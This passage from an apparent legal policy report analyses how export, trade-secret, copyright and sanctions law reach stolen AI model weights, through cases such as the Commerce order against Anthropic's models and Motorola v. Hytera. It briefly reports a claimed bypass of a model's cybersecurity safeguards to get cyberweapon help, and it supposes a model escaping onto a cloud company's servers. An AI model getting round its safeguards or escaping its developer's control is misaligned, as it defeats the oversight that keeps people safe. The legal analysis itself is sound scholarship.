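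On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the weights rule, BIS showed how far it could extend export controls. It issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips that named three of Huawei's Ascend processors. BIS reasoned that the chips had probably been designed with American software or made with equipment based on American technology, which made them subject to the EAR. Their performance put them on the control list, so making and transferring them required licences that BIS had probably never granted. Anyone who used one might therefore be dealing in an item that had been made or transferred in violation of the EAR.

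BIS at first stated in a press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. The Commerce Department soon changed this to a warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out the US measure, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law. After that, a Chinese data centre using the chips had little reason to obey BIS, but a bank or cloud company with business in both countries risked breaking one country's rules by following the other's.

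The same reasoning would have applied to stolen weights while 4E091 was on the list, if BIS had enforced the entry. Copying a covered model to almost any country without a licence would have been a violation. A foreign company that later hosted the file, knowing where it came from, would have been storing and servicing an unlawfully exported item. This was probably the entry's greatest potential use against theft, but the rule's supporters and opponents hardly discussed it.

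Without the entry, the argument often fails at the second step. US-origin weights are still subject to the EAR, but General Prohibition Ten requires a violation, and an export that required no licence isn't one. The prohibition can still apply if the weights went to a Chinese military-intelligence service or to North Korea, but not if they went to an unlisted broker in a country without an embargo.

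Fine-tuning the weights abroad may weaken the case further, because the holder could argue that the result is a new, foreign-made item. American content generally counts toward US jurisdiction over such an item only if that content would itself need a licence for the destination, and unlisted weights usually don't. The argument is questionable when nearly all of the value came from the stolen file, but without a list entry BIS has fewer grounds to rebut it.

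BIS could fix some of this after a theft. The provisions behind "is informed" letters also allow it to publish a Federal Register notice that binds everyone. If it had grounds to fear a military-intelligence or weapons use, it could name the stolen model, describe it by hash and fingerprint, and require a licence for every further transfer. The notice could not make the original export unlawful retroactively, but it would make each later unlicensed sale a violation. General Prohibition Ten could then apply to the buyer's host if it knew of the sale. The developer would have to accept that the notice would make the theft public.

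### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to stop foreigners from using two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added cybersecurity safeguards, to the public on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence "until further notice" to export, reexport or transfer the Mythos or Fable models. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the requirement applied to every destination and to every "foreign person", wherever they were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule would have exempted.

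Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of why the government acted. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and get help with a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

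The department eased the order in stages. On 26 June, it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that Fable 5 returned to the public the same day, after an 18-day shutdown. However, DW quotes an announcement from that evening in which Anthropic promised the return for the next day.

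Lutnick relied on the military-intelligence rule and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The military-intelligence rule was an odd choice for an order covering all foreigners, since it applies to particular users in particular countries. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used the interim-control power before. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

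When the order was issued, 4E091 was still formally on the control list, but the Commerce Department had promised not to enforce it and didn't try to revive it. A letter had the advantage of applying to a named model regardless of its training compute. Commerce could presumably act as fast after a theft. But the June order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. If someone in a permissive jurisdiction had held a copy of Mythos 5 that month, the order would have shut down every copy except that one.

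### Is using a model remotely an export?

The legal dispute over the order depended on what, if anything, a user receives. A user who asks Claude a question from Paris gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

For years, BIS had not treated this kind of service as an export. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the same view of software hosted on American servers, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The 2025 rule on weights also put no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces.

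Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on this history to argue that giving users access to Fable is not a deemed export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable's users see neither its weights nor its architecture. The government could answer that users can distil a model by asking it enough questions, so access amounts to a slow release. The essay replies that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the EAR still exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule.

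Rozenshtein discusses a narrower theory. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using certain items, and a model's answer might contain such information, for example instructions for a cyberweapon. That could justify a control on particular answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

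An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. According to Rasser, the company's most consequential argument was that a power of such economic importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. The critics have the stronger argument on ordinary remote use. The department's strongest point is that Congress wrote the 2018 Act broadly, and courts usually defer to the executive on exports. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* pointed out that easing the order did little to settle whether export controls were the right tool.

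The dispute over whether remote use is an export gives little help to someone who steals the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay agrees that access to them is probably a release. The dispute does affect a broker who keeps the stolen file and sells access per query. If remote use isn't an export, his customers receive nothing that needs a licence. They might still break General Prohibition Ten by knowingly using an unlawfully exported item, but only if the original export was unlawful.

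### Can a thief publish the weights out of the rules?

Information and software that are "published" are not subject to the EAR. They count as published when someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on their further dissemination, for example by posting them on a website open to all. The definition doesn't specify who must post them or whether that person must have the right to, so weights that a thief puts on a public download site seem to qualify.

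The best counter-argument is that stolen weights do carry a restriction, because the developer never agreed to their distribution. A court might also be reluctant to let a thief change the weights' legal status by releasing them. The State Department, which controls exports of military technology under separate regulations, likewise proposed in 2015 to state that an unauthorised release does not place technical data in the public domain. It described this as a clarification of existing law, but left it out of the rules it finalised the next year.

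The thief's reading is still the more natural one. The definition depends on what the public can actually get, and in 2025 BIS likewise described closed weights as weights that had not been made publicly available, and listed thieves among the people who might have access to them. On that wording, a stolen model is still closed if the thief keeps it private, but not if anyone can download it. BIS's reasons for not controlling open models fit a leak less well. It judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of letting people publish them outweighed the risks for now. Both judgments might be wrong for a leaked frontier model. But BIS also left out models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, partly because copies of their weights were already stored around the world and controls would be ineffective. That reasoning would apply to a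 widely downloaded leak regardless of who uploaded it.

The uploader exported the weights by copying them out of the country, and if that export needed a licence, it remains a violation after publication. But General Prohibition Ten covers only items subject to the EAR, so once the weights count as published, downloaders can store, use and adapt them without breaking it. This creates a perverse incentive for brokers to release the model publicly for free, since doing so can protect customers who fear prosecution.

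Under the 2025 rule, ECCN 4E091 did not cover closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. If leaked weights counted as published, a public leak of weights stolen from the leading developer could have removed the controls on nearly all of its competitors' models too. BIS justified the exemption by saying that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was freely available, and that reasoning applies equally when the stronger model is available because of a leak.

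### The free-speech objection

Under a licence requirement, people must get the government's permission before they share information. When the information is speech, American courts call this a prior restraint and are very reluctant to allow it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment protections.

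The precedents come from 1990s disputes over encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and the US government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2000 another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

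Defenders of controls reply that weights are different because no human wrote them or can read them. This distinction is fair but perhaps not decisive, since researchers share weights so that others can study how models work. A better reply is that the government may regulate what code does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. A control on weights that can help build a weapon looks similar, provided it doesn't depend on the opinions in the model's output.

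The procedure is harder to defend, because courts that allow licensing of speech have usually required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, although they can still bring constitutional claims. If courts decided that weights are speech, an order that lasts "until further notice", such as the one Lutnick sent, would be hard to justify under those requirements.

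The First Amendment objection is much weaker for stolen weights. The 2025 rule left developers free to publish their own models, which is the situation closest to Bernstein's. The government can punish the theft of a manuscript or a weights file without showing that the contents are dangerous. Someone who only reposts weights that a thief has already put online has a stronger First Amendment claim. In 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call but had played no part in recording it. But that call informed listeners about a public dispute, whereas most people who repost weights are passing on a tool.

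### Export law in Europe, Britain and China

Neither the European Union nor Britain created an equivalent of 4E091 when the United States did. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation treats sending software or technology out of the bloc electronically as an export. Items not on the control list can still need a licence if they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to a military use in a country under an arms embargo. National authorities can impose this requirement by notifying the exporter, much as BIS does. British law comes from the same European system and works similarly.

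The EU's list also exempts technology and software in the public domain, and under a note to the definition, copyright restrictions don't take an item out of the public domain. A developer therefore could not rely on its copyright alone to keep posted weights within the controls. It is less clear whether trade-secret rights would count as a restriction.

China has a broader set of export controls. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and data as well as goods, and it lets the government control unlisted items that threaten national security. A separate catalogue restricts exports of particular technologies. In 2020 China added algorithms for personalised recommendations to the catalogue, while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Chinese officials could easily apply the law or the catalogue to weights stolen from a Chinese company.

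These laws all restrict exports, so they do little against someone who keeps a stolen American model in a permissive jurisdiction and runs it there. They become useful if the file passes through a cooperative country on its way to someone else. For example, if a broker keeps a copy for sale on a server in Frankfurt and has a buyer in Russia, German authorities can stop the transfer under their own law, without deciding whether US export law applies in Germany.

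## Trade-secret and copyright claims across borders

Export rules apply when weights move, while trade-secret law also applies when someone keeps the weights and runs them. A developer can enforce it without waiting for a government to act, by suing the thief, the thief's customers and anyone they pass the file to. Prosecutors can also bring charges on much the same facts. These cases don't depend on control lists or compute thresholds, but the weights must be secret and the court must have jurisdiction over the defendant.

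### Why closed weights qualify

In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made trade-secret theft a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) gave owners a federal civil claim. Both statutes use the same definition of a trade secret.

The first part of the definition of a trade secret covers all types of scientific and technical information, including programs and codes, however the owner stores it. A file of model weights fits easily, even though nobody can read the numbers.

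The information must also be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. A closed model's customers see its answers but not its weights. Reverse engineering is a proper means, so a rival may lawfully try to deduce the weights from the answers, but researchers have recovered only small parts of a commercial model that way.

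The secrecy must also give the information economic value. This element is easy to prove because a competitor with the file could offer the same service without paying to train the model. Weights that the developer has published meet neither requirement.

Defendants are most likely to attack the last element, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Measures can be reasonable even if they fail. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets even though he had got files past the company's data-loss software. A developer that let hundreds of employees copy the weights without logging it, or gave them to a hosting partner without a confidentiality agreement, would have a much weaker case. A public security commitment that the developer hadn't kept would also help the defence.

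The civil claim and the ordinary theft offence also require a link to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. In 2012 an appeals court threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken Goldman Sachs's trading code, because the bank used the code only internally and never meant to sell it. Congress widened the wording that year to include products and services used in commerce as well as those made for sale. A model kept in-house is therefore probably covered if it supports something the developer sells.

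### Holders who did not steal anything

A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it wrongfully. Someone who receives the secret from a thief is liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it was stolen. Any buyer who gets a frontier model from an anonymous broker for a fraction of its training cost has reason to know that it was stolen.

A start-up that believes it has bought a licensed model owes nothing for what it did before it had reason to suspect otherwise. If the developer then sends it a letter documenting a fingerprint match and the start-up keeps running the model, its further use is misappropriation, even if it never answers the letter. In exceptional cases, a court may let a user who relied on the model in good faith pay a royalty instead of stopping.

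"Use" of a trade secret includes selling a service based on it and relying on it to speed up research, so a laboratory that privately trained its own model on a stolen model's answers would be using the stolen model. A court can also order a defendant to destroy models. Private claimants have sought the destruction of any model that unlawfully incorporates someone's information, and the US Federal Trade Commission has required it in privacy cases, according to *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, an alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An order concerning stolen weights would need to cover models fine-tuned from them as well as the original file.

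The definition of misappropriation fits less well if the model moved itself. One part covers secrets obtained through a "person" who used improper means, and a model is not a person. Another covers secrets acquired by accident or mistake, if the recipient finds out before materially changing its position. A developer might rely on that part against a cloud company that discovers an escaped model on its servers and keeps it. No court has ruled on this argument.

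### The reach of American law

The 1996 Act contains two main offences. Economic espionage (section 1831) means stealing, copying, buying or possessing a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. An individual can get up to 15 years in prison. Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) carries up to ten years and requires no foreign state. The defendant must intend someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and must know or intend that the owner will be harmed. Both offences cover people who knowingly receive or buy stolen secrets, so they reach the broker's customers. Someone who posted a model out of principle could argue that they intended no economic benefit for anyone, though prosecutors would point to the companies that were bound to download it.

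Section 1837 extends these offences to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if somebody committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Copying a model from a server in Virginia should satisfy the second condition even if the hacker was abroad.

A foreign buyer is a harder case. If he commissioned the theft, the copying in Virginia was part of his offence. If he first heard of the model a year later and bought it from a foreign broker, he can argue that the American part of the theft was over before he became involved. The developer would then look for a later act in the United States, such as renting servers or pitching to customers.

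### Motorola v. Hytera

The leading case on how far the civil claim reaches is between Motorola Solutions and Shenzhen-based Hytera, the two main competitors in two-way radios. Around 2007, Hytera was struggling to build a digital radio to match Motorola's. It hired three engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, two of whom downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents before leaving. Hytera put sections of Motorola's source code into its own products, and small coding mistakes appeared in the same places in both companies' code.

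Motorola sued Hytera in Illinois in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the trial judge cut to $543.7 million. On appeal, Hytera no longer disputed the theft and challenged only the damages, arguing among other things that American law gave Motorola no right to profits from sales outside the United States.

The Seventh Circuit rejected this for trade secrets in a published opinion in July 2024. Section 1837 applies to "this chapter" of the criminal code, and Congress later added the civil claim to the same chapter without changing section 1837. Hytera replied that "offense" means a crime, but the judges thought the word could include a civil wrong.

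The court then had to find an act in the United States "in furtherance of" the misappropriation. Congress had borrowed that phrase from conspiracy law, where the act need not itself be illegal. Hytera had shown its radios to customers at American trade shows, which the court considered more than enough, because marketing a product that contains a stolen secret is itself a use of the secret. Motorola did not have to prove that any particular foreign sale resulted from a trade show. Once one qualifying act had taken place in the United States, Motorola could recover the profits the whole operation had earned worldwide.

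The court limited the copyright damages, however, to American sales, and expected the award of $136.3 million to shrink, perhaps by a factor of about ten. American copyright law doesn't apply abroad, so to recover for foreign sales Motorola needed to show a completed infringement inside the United States that led to them. It pointed to its main code server in Illinois, but it kept identical copies on servers in other countries, including Malaysia, and its own expert admitted that he couldn't tell which copy the engineers had used. An AI developer that keeps its weights in data centres in several countries has the same problem, and needs logs that show which copy the thief took. Even those might not be enough, since two other appeals courts have refused to award foreign damages where the only American act was a download from a US server to a computer abroad.

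The trade-secret award survived in full. It consisted of $135.8 million for Hytera's profits and twice that, $271.6 million, in punitive damages, the most the statute allows. The court noted that Motorola could have claimed more by another route, adding its own lost profits of $86.2 million to the $73.6 million that Hytera had saved on research and development:

86.2 + 73.6 = $159.8 million.

The second route could suit a developer whose weights were stolen, because the developer may have lost few customers while the thief saved the entire cost of training. If that cost was $1 billion, punitive damages of twice that amount would bring the total to $3 billion, before any lost profits.

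Other courts may not follow the Seventh Circuit. In *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024), contributors to the Transnational Litigation Blog wrote that the ruling seemed inconsistent with the Supreme Court's concerns about applying American law abroad, and were surprised at how easily the judges had applied a criminal provision to a civil claim. Hytera (2025) raised the same question in a petition to the Supreme Court. The damages still stood in August 2026. The dispute may matter less for weights copied from an American server than it did for Motorola, since the theft itself takes place at least partly in the United States.

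### The Shenzhen suit and the worldwide sales ban

Motorola has taken longer to collect from Hytera than it took to win the case. Besides the damages, the trial judge had ordered Hytera to pay a royalty equal to all its profits on the radios from July 2019 onwards. Hytera didn't pay the royalty, and in August 2023 the court held it in contempt. Critical Comms' *Motorola v Hytera* reports that the judge lifted the finding after Hytera paid the money into an escrow account, to be held until the appeals ended.

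Meanwhile, in June 2022, Hytera had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its newer H-Series radios used none of Motorola's secrets or code. The Seventh Circuit later called this the "long-secret Shenzhen case". A Chinese declaration could have given Hytera a judgment to use against the American one. In March 2024 the Illinois court first barred Hytera from asking the Chinese court to protect the suit, as Law360 reported, and then ordered Hytera to withdraw it.

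Hytera didn't comply. On 2 April, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day until it obeyed (*Order for Contempt Sanctions*, 2024). The ban covered every type of radio Hytera made, including analogue models unrelated to the theft. Hytera had to announce the ban on its website in every language the site used and send the order to all its dealers and customers. In response, Hytera gave up the Shenzhen suit, and in mid-April the appeals court suspended both the ban and the fine.

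An Illinois judge cannot stop a shop in Shenzhen from selling a radio. Hytera complied with the order because it had American business to lose, its dealers in many countries now held a copy of the order, and its main customers included governments and emergency services, which are wary of suppliers in contempt of court.

The Illinois court considered the H-Series again the next year. Hytera said it had redesigned the radios, but in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) the court found that they were built on the same foundation as the old ones and were "in truth substantially the same product". It held Hytera in contempt again and ordered it to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. A developer could cite the court's reasoning about the redesign against anyone who fine-tunes a stolen model and renames it.

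By July 2026, Hytera had paid $232 million of a judgment that had reached $631.6 million with interest and costs, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026). Hytera had also paid $61 million in royalties on an older line. It reported owing about $116 million more on the H-Series but was appealing, and the trial court had not yet recalculated the copyright damages. Nine years after suing, Motorola had collected nearly half of the original award from a solvent company with a reputation to protect.

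Hytera also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. According to NTD's *Chinese Company Targeted Motorola Trade Secrets, Fined $50 Million* (2026), a judge in March 2026 fined it $50 million, put it on probation for five years, and ordered it to pay $214 million in restitution, less what it had already paid Motorola. Jiemian, a Chinese business outlet, says Hytera has until the end of 2029 to pay the fine. Prosecutors also charged seven employees in 2021. One pleaded guilty, and nobody has arrested the other six.

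ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, won an even larger award, over $800 million, against Xtal, a Silicon Valley start-up founded by a former ASML engineer. It got less from the award because Xtal was by then bankrupt. *Protecting Our Edge* (Jensen 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, links the stolen technology to DJEL, a Chinese company that the Chinese government later accepted into its "little giants" programme for promising firms. ASML had trouble investigating DJEL in China and resorted to asking customers not to deal with it. A broker in the test case would be much more like Xtal than Hytera, because he might have a rented server and a cryptocurrency wallet that he could abandon.

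### United States v. Linwei Ding

The AI criminal case closest to weight theft ended in a sentence of just under a year. Ding, who worked on the software in Google's supercomputing data centres, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between 2022 and 2023. During that time he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Indicts Chinese National for Stealing Google LLC Trade Secrets* (2024) describes how he did it. He copied text into the Notes application on his laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, which helped him get past the company's monitoring.

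According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The department's account doesn't mention model weights. Ding stole knowledge of how to build a system for training models, which a recipient would need years and a great deal of money to exploit, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately. Weights would also have been harder to take his way, because a terabyte of data is too large to paste into a notes application.

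Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024, and a year later expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen. In June Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August.

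The government's evidence included Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing power. Prosecutors also said he planned to work with two state-controlled bodies. Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues belonged to the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government.

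On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

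Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison, which is a weak deterrent to an engineer with an offer of millions from a foreign company. Prosecutors could bring the case only because Ding was still living in California.

### When the holder is a state

Section 1831 seems written for theft by a foreign intelligence service, but prosecutors have struggled to use it even against a state-owned manufacturer. In 2012 they charged Pangang Group, a Chinese steel and chemicals company, over the theft of DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts how Pangang first argued that the government had never properly served it with a summons. Its repeated wins on that point helped prompt a 2016 change to the federal rules. Pangang then claimed foreign sovereign immunity and lost twice on appeal, in 2021 and 2025. The trial opened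 on 7 July 2026. Six days later the government permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. Walter Liew, the California engineer who supplied the secrets, had received a 15-year sentence in 2014.

Pangang lost on immunity because state ownership alone doesn't make a company part of the state. An intelligence service is part of the state, and its immunity is much stronger. In 2020 an appeals court dismissed a suit against Qatar by Elliott Broidy, an American political fundraiser, who alleged that its agents had hacked his computers and stolen trade secrets, among other things. The court held that the alleged hacking was not commercial activity and did not fit the law's other exceptions to immunity. If a developer sued the intelligence service that held its weights, the court would very probably dismiss that suit too. The developer would have a better chance against a company that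 later received the model from that service and sold products abroad.

### When the secret gets out

Information can stop being a trade secret even if a thief made it public. The best-known example involves the scrambling system on DVDs. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which unlocked the discs, appeared on the internet, and hundreds of people reposted it. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the system, sued Andrew Bunner and others that December and won a preliminary injunction. The trial judge worried that refusing the injunction would encourage thieves to post secrets as fast and as widely as possible.

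The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an order could be compatible with free speech if trade-secret law justified it. In 2004 a lower appeals court decided that trade-secret law did not justify the order against Bunner, because the program had probably spread so far by the first hearing that there was no secret left to protect. The court added that a posting does not necessarily destroy a trade secret if it is obscure, brief or otherwise limited, so that the people who could use the information don't generally learn it.

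A developer whose weights appear online therefore has a few hours or days to preserve the secret through legal action. It has one advantage over the DVD association, because DeCSS was short enough to print on T-shirts and a terabyte of weights is much harder to pass on. If the first host removes the file after three hours, there may be only a handful of complete copies. Once companies and hobbyists in several countries have the model, the developer can still claim damages from the original thief, but its claim against somebody who downloads the file a month later will probably fail.

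### Can copyright fill the gap?

Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so it would be the natural fallback after a public leak. But model weights may not qualify, because American copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in 2025 when it upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner named an AI system as its sole creator. People choose a model's design, training data and settings, but an optimisation program then computes the weights, and no engineer could predict their individual values.

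A developer's lawyers could answer that photographers don't control every detail of a picture either, and that choosing and arranging the training data is creative work that shapes the result. The comparison is not very convincing, because a photographer can see what the picture will look like, while engineers are aiming for a level of performance, and copyright doesn't protect how well something works. The developer's strongest claims are to the human-written code and documents that a thief takes along with the weights. British law appears more favorable to developers, since it gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the necessary arrangements, but the government has consulted on abolishing that rule.

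Copyright owners whose work a model has memorised may have a better claim over leaked weights than the developer does. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The High Court in London held the same month that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they stored no pictures. If the Munich view prevails, a songwriter might be able to stop a German host from distributing a leaked model that has memorised their lyrics, even when the developer could not.

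Developers still turn to copyright because American law gives websites a stronger reason to act on a copyright complaint than on a trade-secret complaint. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. But the DTSA states that it is not an intellectual-property law for the purposes of other statutes, so a site can probably ignore a trade-secret complaint about a user's upload. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that receives a proper copyright notice keeps its protection from damages only if it removes the file promptly. The uploader can object, and the site then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice is liable for the harm.

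Meta began sharing the LLaMA weights with approved researchers on 24 February 2023. About a week later, somebody leaked them through a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other instead of from one host. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, and GitHub took down a popular script for fetching the weights. The script's programmer argued publicly that nobody could own a copyright in weights, but no court ever ruled on the point.

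Meta's takedown notices made LLaMA a little harder to find on large, law-abiding sites but did not affect the torrent, which had no host to notify. By mid-March programmers had got the model running on ordinary laptops, and a Stanford team had published a fine-tuned version. In July Meta released the model's successor for almost anyone to use. By the time Meta sent the notices, too many people had the file for them to stop its spread. A developer with more to lose would presumably send notices within hours.

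### Unknown thieves and innocent hosts

A court can make orders against unidentified people. In May 2021 a criminal gang encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service and threatened to publish patients' records. On 20 May the High Court in Dublin prohibited "persons unknown" from selling, publishing or sharing the data. Nobody expected the gang to obey, but the health service wanted an order it could show to internet companies, which would risk contempt of court if they knew of the order and still carried the files.

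Some of the records appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Users downloaded them 23 times before the site removed them. The court ordered Chronicle, the Google company that owns VirusTotal, to hand over what it knew about the accounts involved. A developer could use this kind of order to trace the first people to download a leaked model, while there are still few of them.

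The injunction did not recover the stolen data. The gang supplied a free decryption key on the day the court made the order, but the key only let the health service read its own systems again, and the gang kept threatening to publish the data. That December, the health service received a copy of the data from the US Department of Justice, through the police. No one could show that the gang had deleted its copy.

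Two hospitals in northern New York, Carthage Area Hospital and Claxton-Hepburn Medical Center, tried to recover stolen data through the company hosting it. The LockBit ransomware gang stole their records in 2023 and stored them with Wasabi, a cloud company in Boston. The hospitals sued LockBit's unknown members to get a court order that Wasabi could act on, asking for the data to be returned and the copy on Wasabi's servers deleted. Wasabi had already given the FBI a copy. There is no indication that LockBit returned anything, and the gang could have kept copies elsewhere even if the hospitals had got everything they wanted from Wasabi.

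The hospitals wanted a copy of the stolen data to find out whose records the gang had. A developer already has its weights, so it needs the host to delete the stolen copy promptly and hand over the access logs. A cooperative company will often do both once a court order protects it from its customer's complaints. The DTSA offers a stronger measure, in which a judge sends marshals to seize property without warning the defendant, but only against someone who took part in the misappropriation, which excludes an innocent host.

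### Europe, China and Russia

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret almost as American law does, and it also covers later holders who knew or ought to have known of the theft. Courts can order a holder to destroy electronic files. A person who acquired the secret in good faith may be able to pay compensation instead if such an order would cause them disproportionate harm. The Directive also bans making, selling, importing or storing goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, though it is unclear whether a model that customers use only over the internet counts as goods. A judgment from one member state is enforceable in the others, so a developer that finds copies in Frankfurt and Warsaw may need only one judgment.

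On paper, Chinese law is no weaker. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects commercially valuable information that isn't publicly known and that its owner has taken steps to keep confidential. It covers third parties who know or should know of the theft, and it allows damages of up to five times the loss in malicious, serious cases. Chinese courts do apply it. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court awarded the carmaker Geely about 640 million yuan, some $88 million, against its rival WM Motor, and set a penalty of 1 million yuan for each day that WM disobeyed its orders. But both companies were Chinese. An American developer might have a reasonable chance against a small private company in Shenzhen, and almost none against a state laboratory.

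A developer would have to sue in China from scratch, because Chinese courts do not in practice enforce foreign injunctions over trade secrets. They can recognise a final foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and in 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment for money. But the Supreme People's Court's 2021 guidance, which made recognition easier, excludes intellectual-property and unfair-competition cases. An interim order, which a developer in a hurry would want, is even harder to enforce because it is not a final judgment.

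Russia is even less promising. It has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, and its commercial courts do not enforce foreign interim orders. Since 2020, Russian companies under Western sanctions have been able to move many disputes to Russian courts and ask those courts to bar the other side from litigating abroad. A developer that sued such a company in California could face a Russian order to drop the case, with a penalty as large as its claim if it continued.

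## Sanctions and trade pressure on recipients and host states

The US government can forbid American banks, investors and exporters to deal with whoever has the stolen weights, even if a Russian court obstructs the developer's lawsuit. Sanctions don't need the host country's help because they bind people at home and put pressure on foreign companies that want to keep doing business with them. Some measures target the holder, along with anyone who financed the theft or bought the weights. Others target the country that shelters the holder, in the hope that its government will decide the holder isn't worth the trouble. Neither kind deletes existing copies, so at best they contain the model or deter further thefts.

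### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

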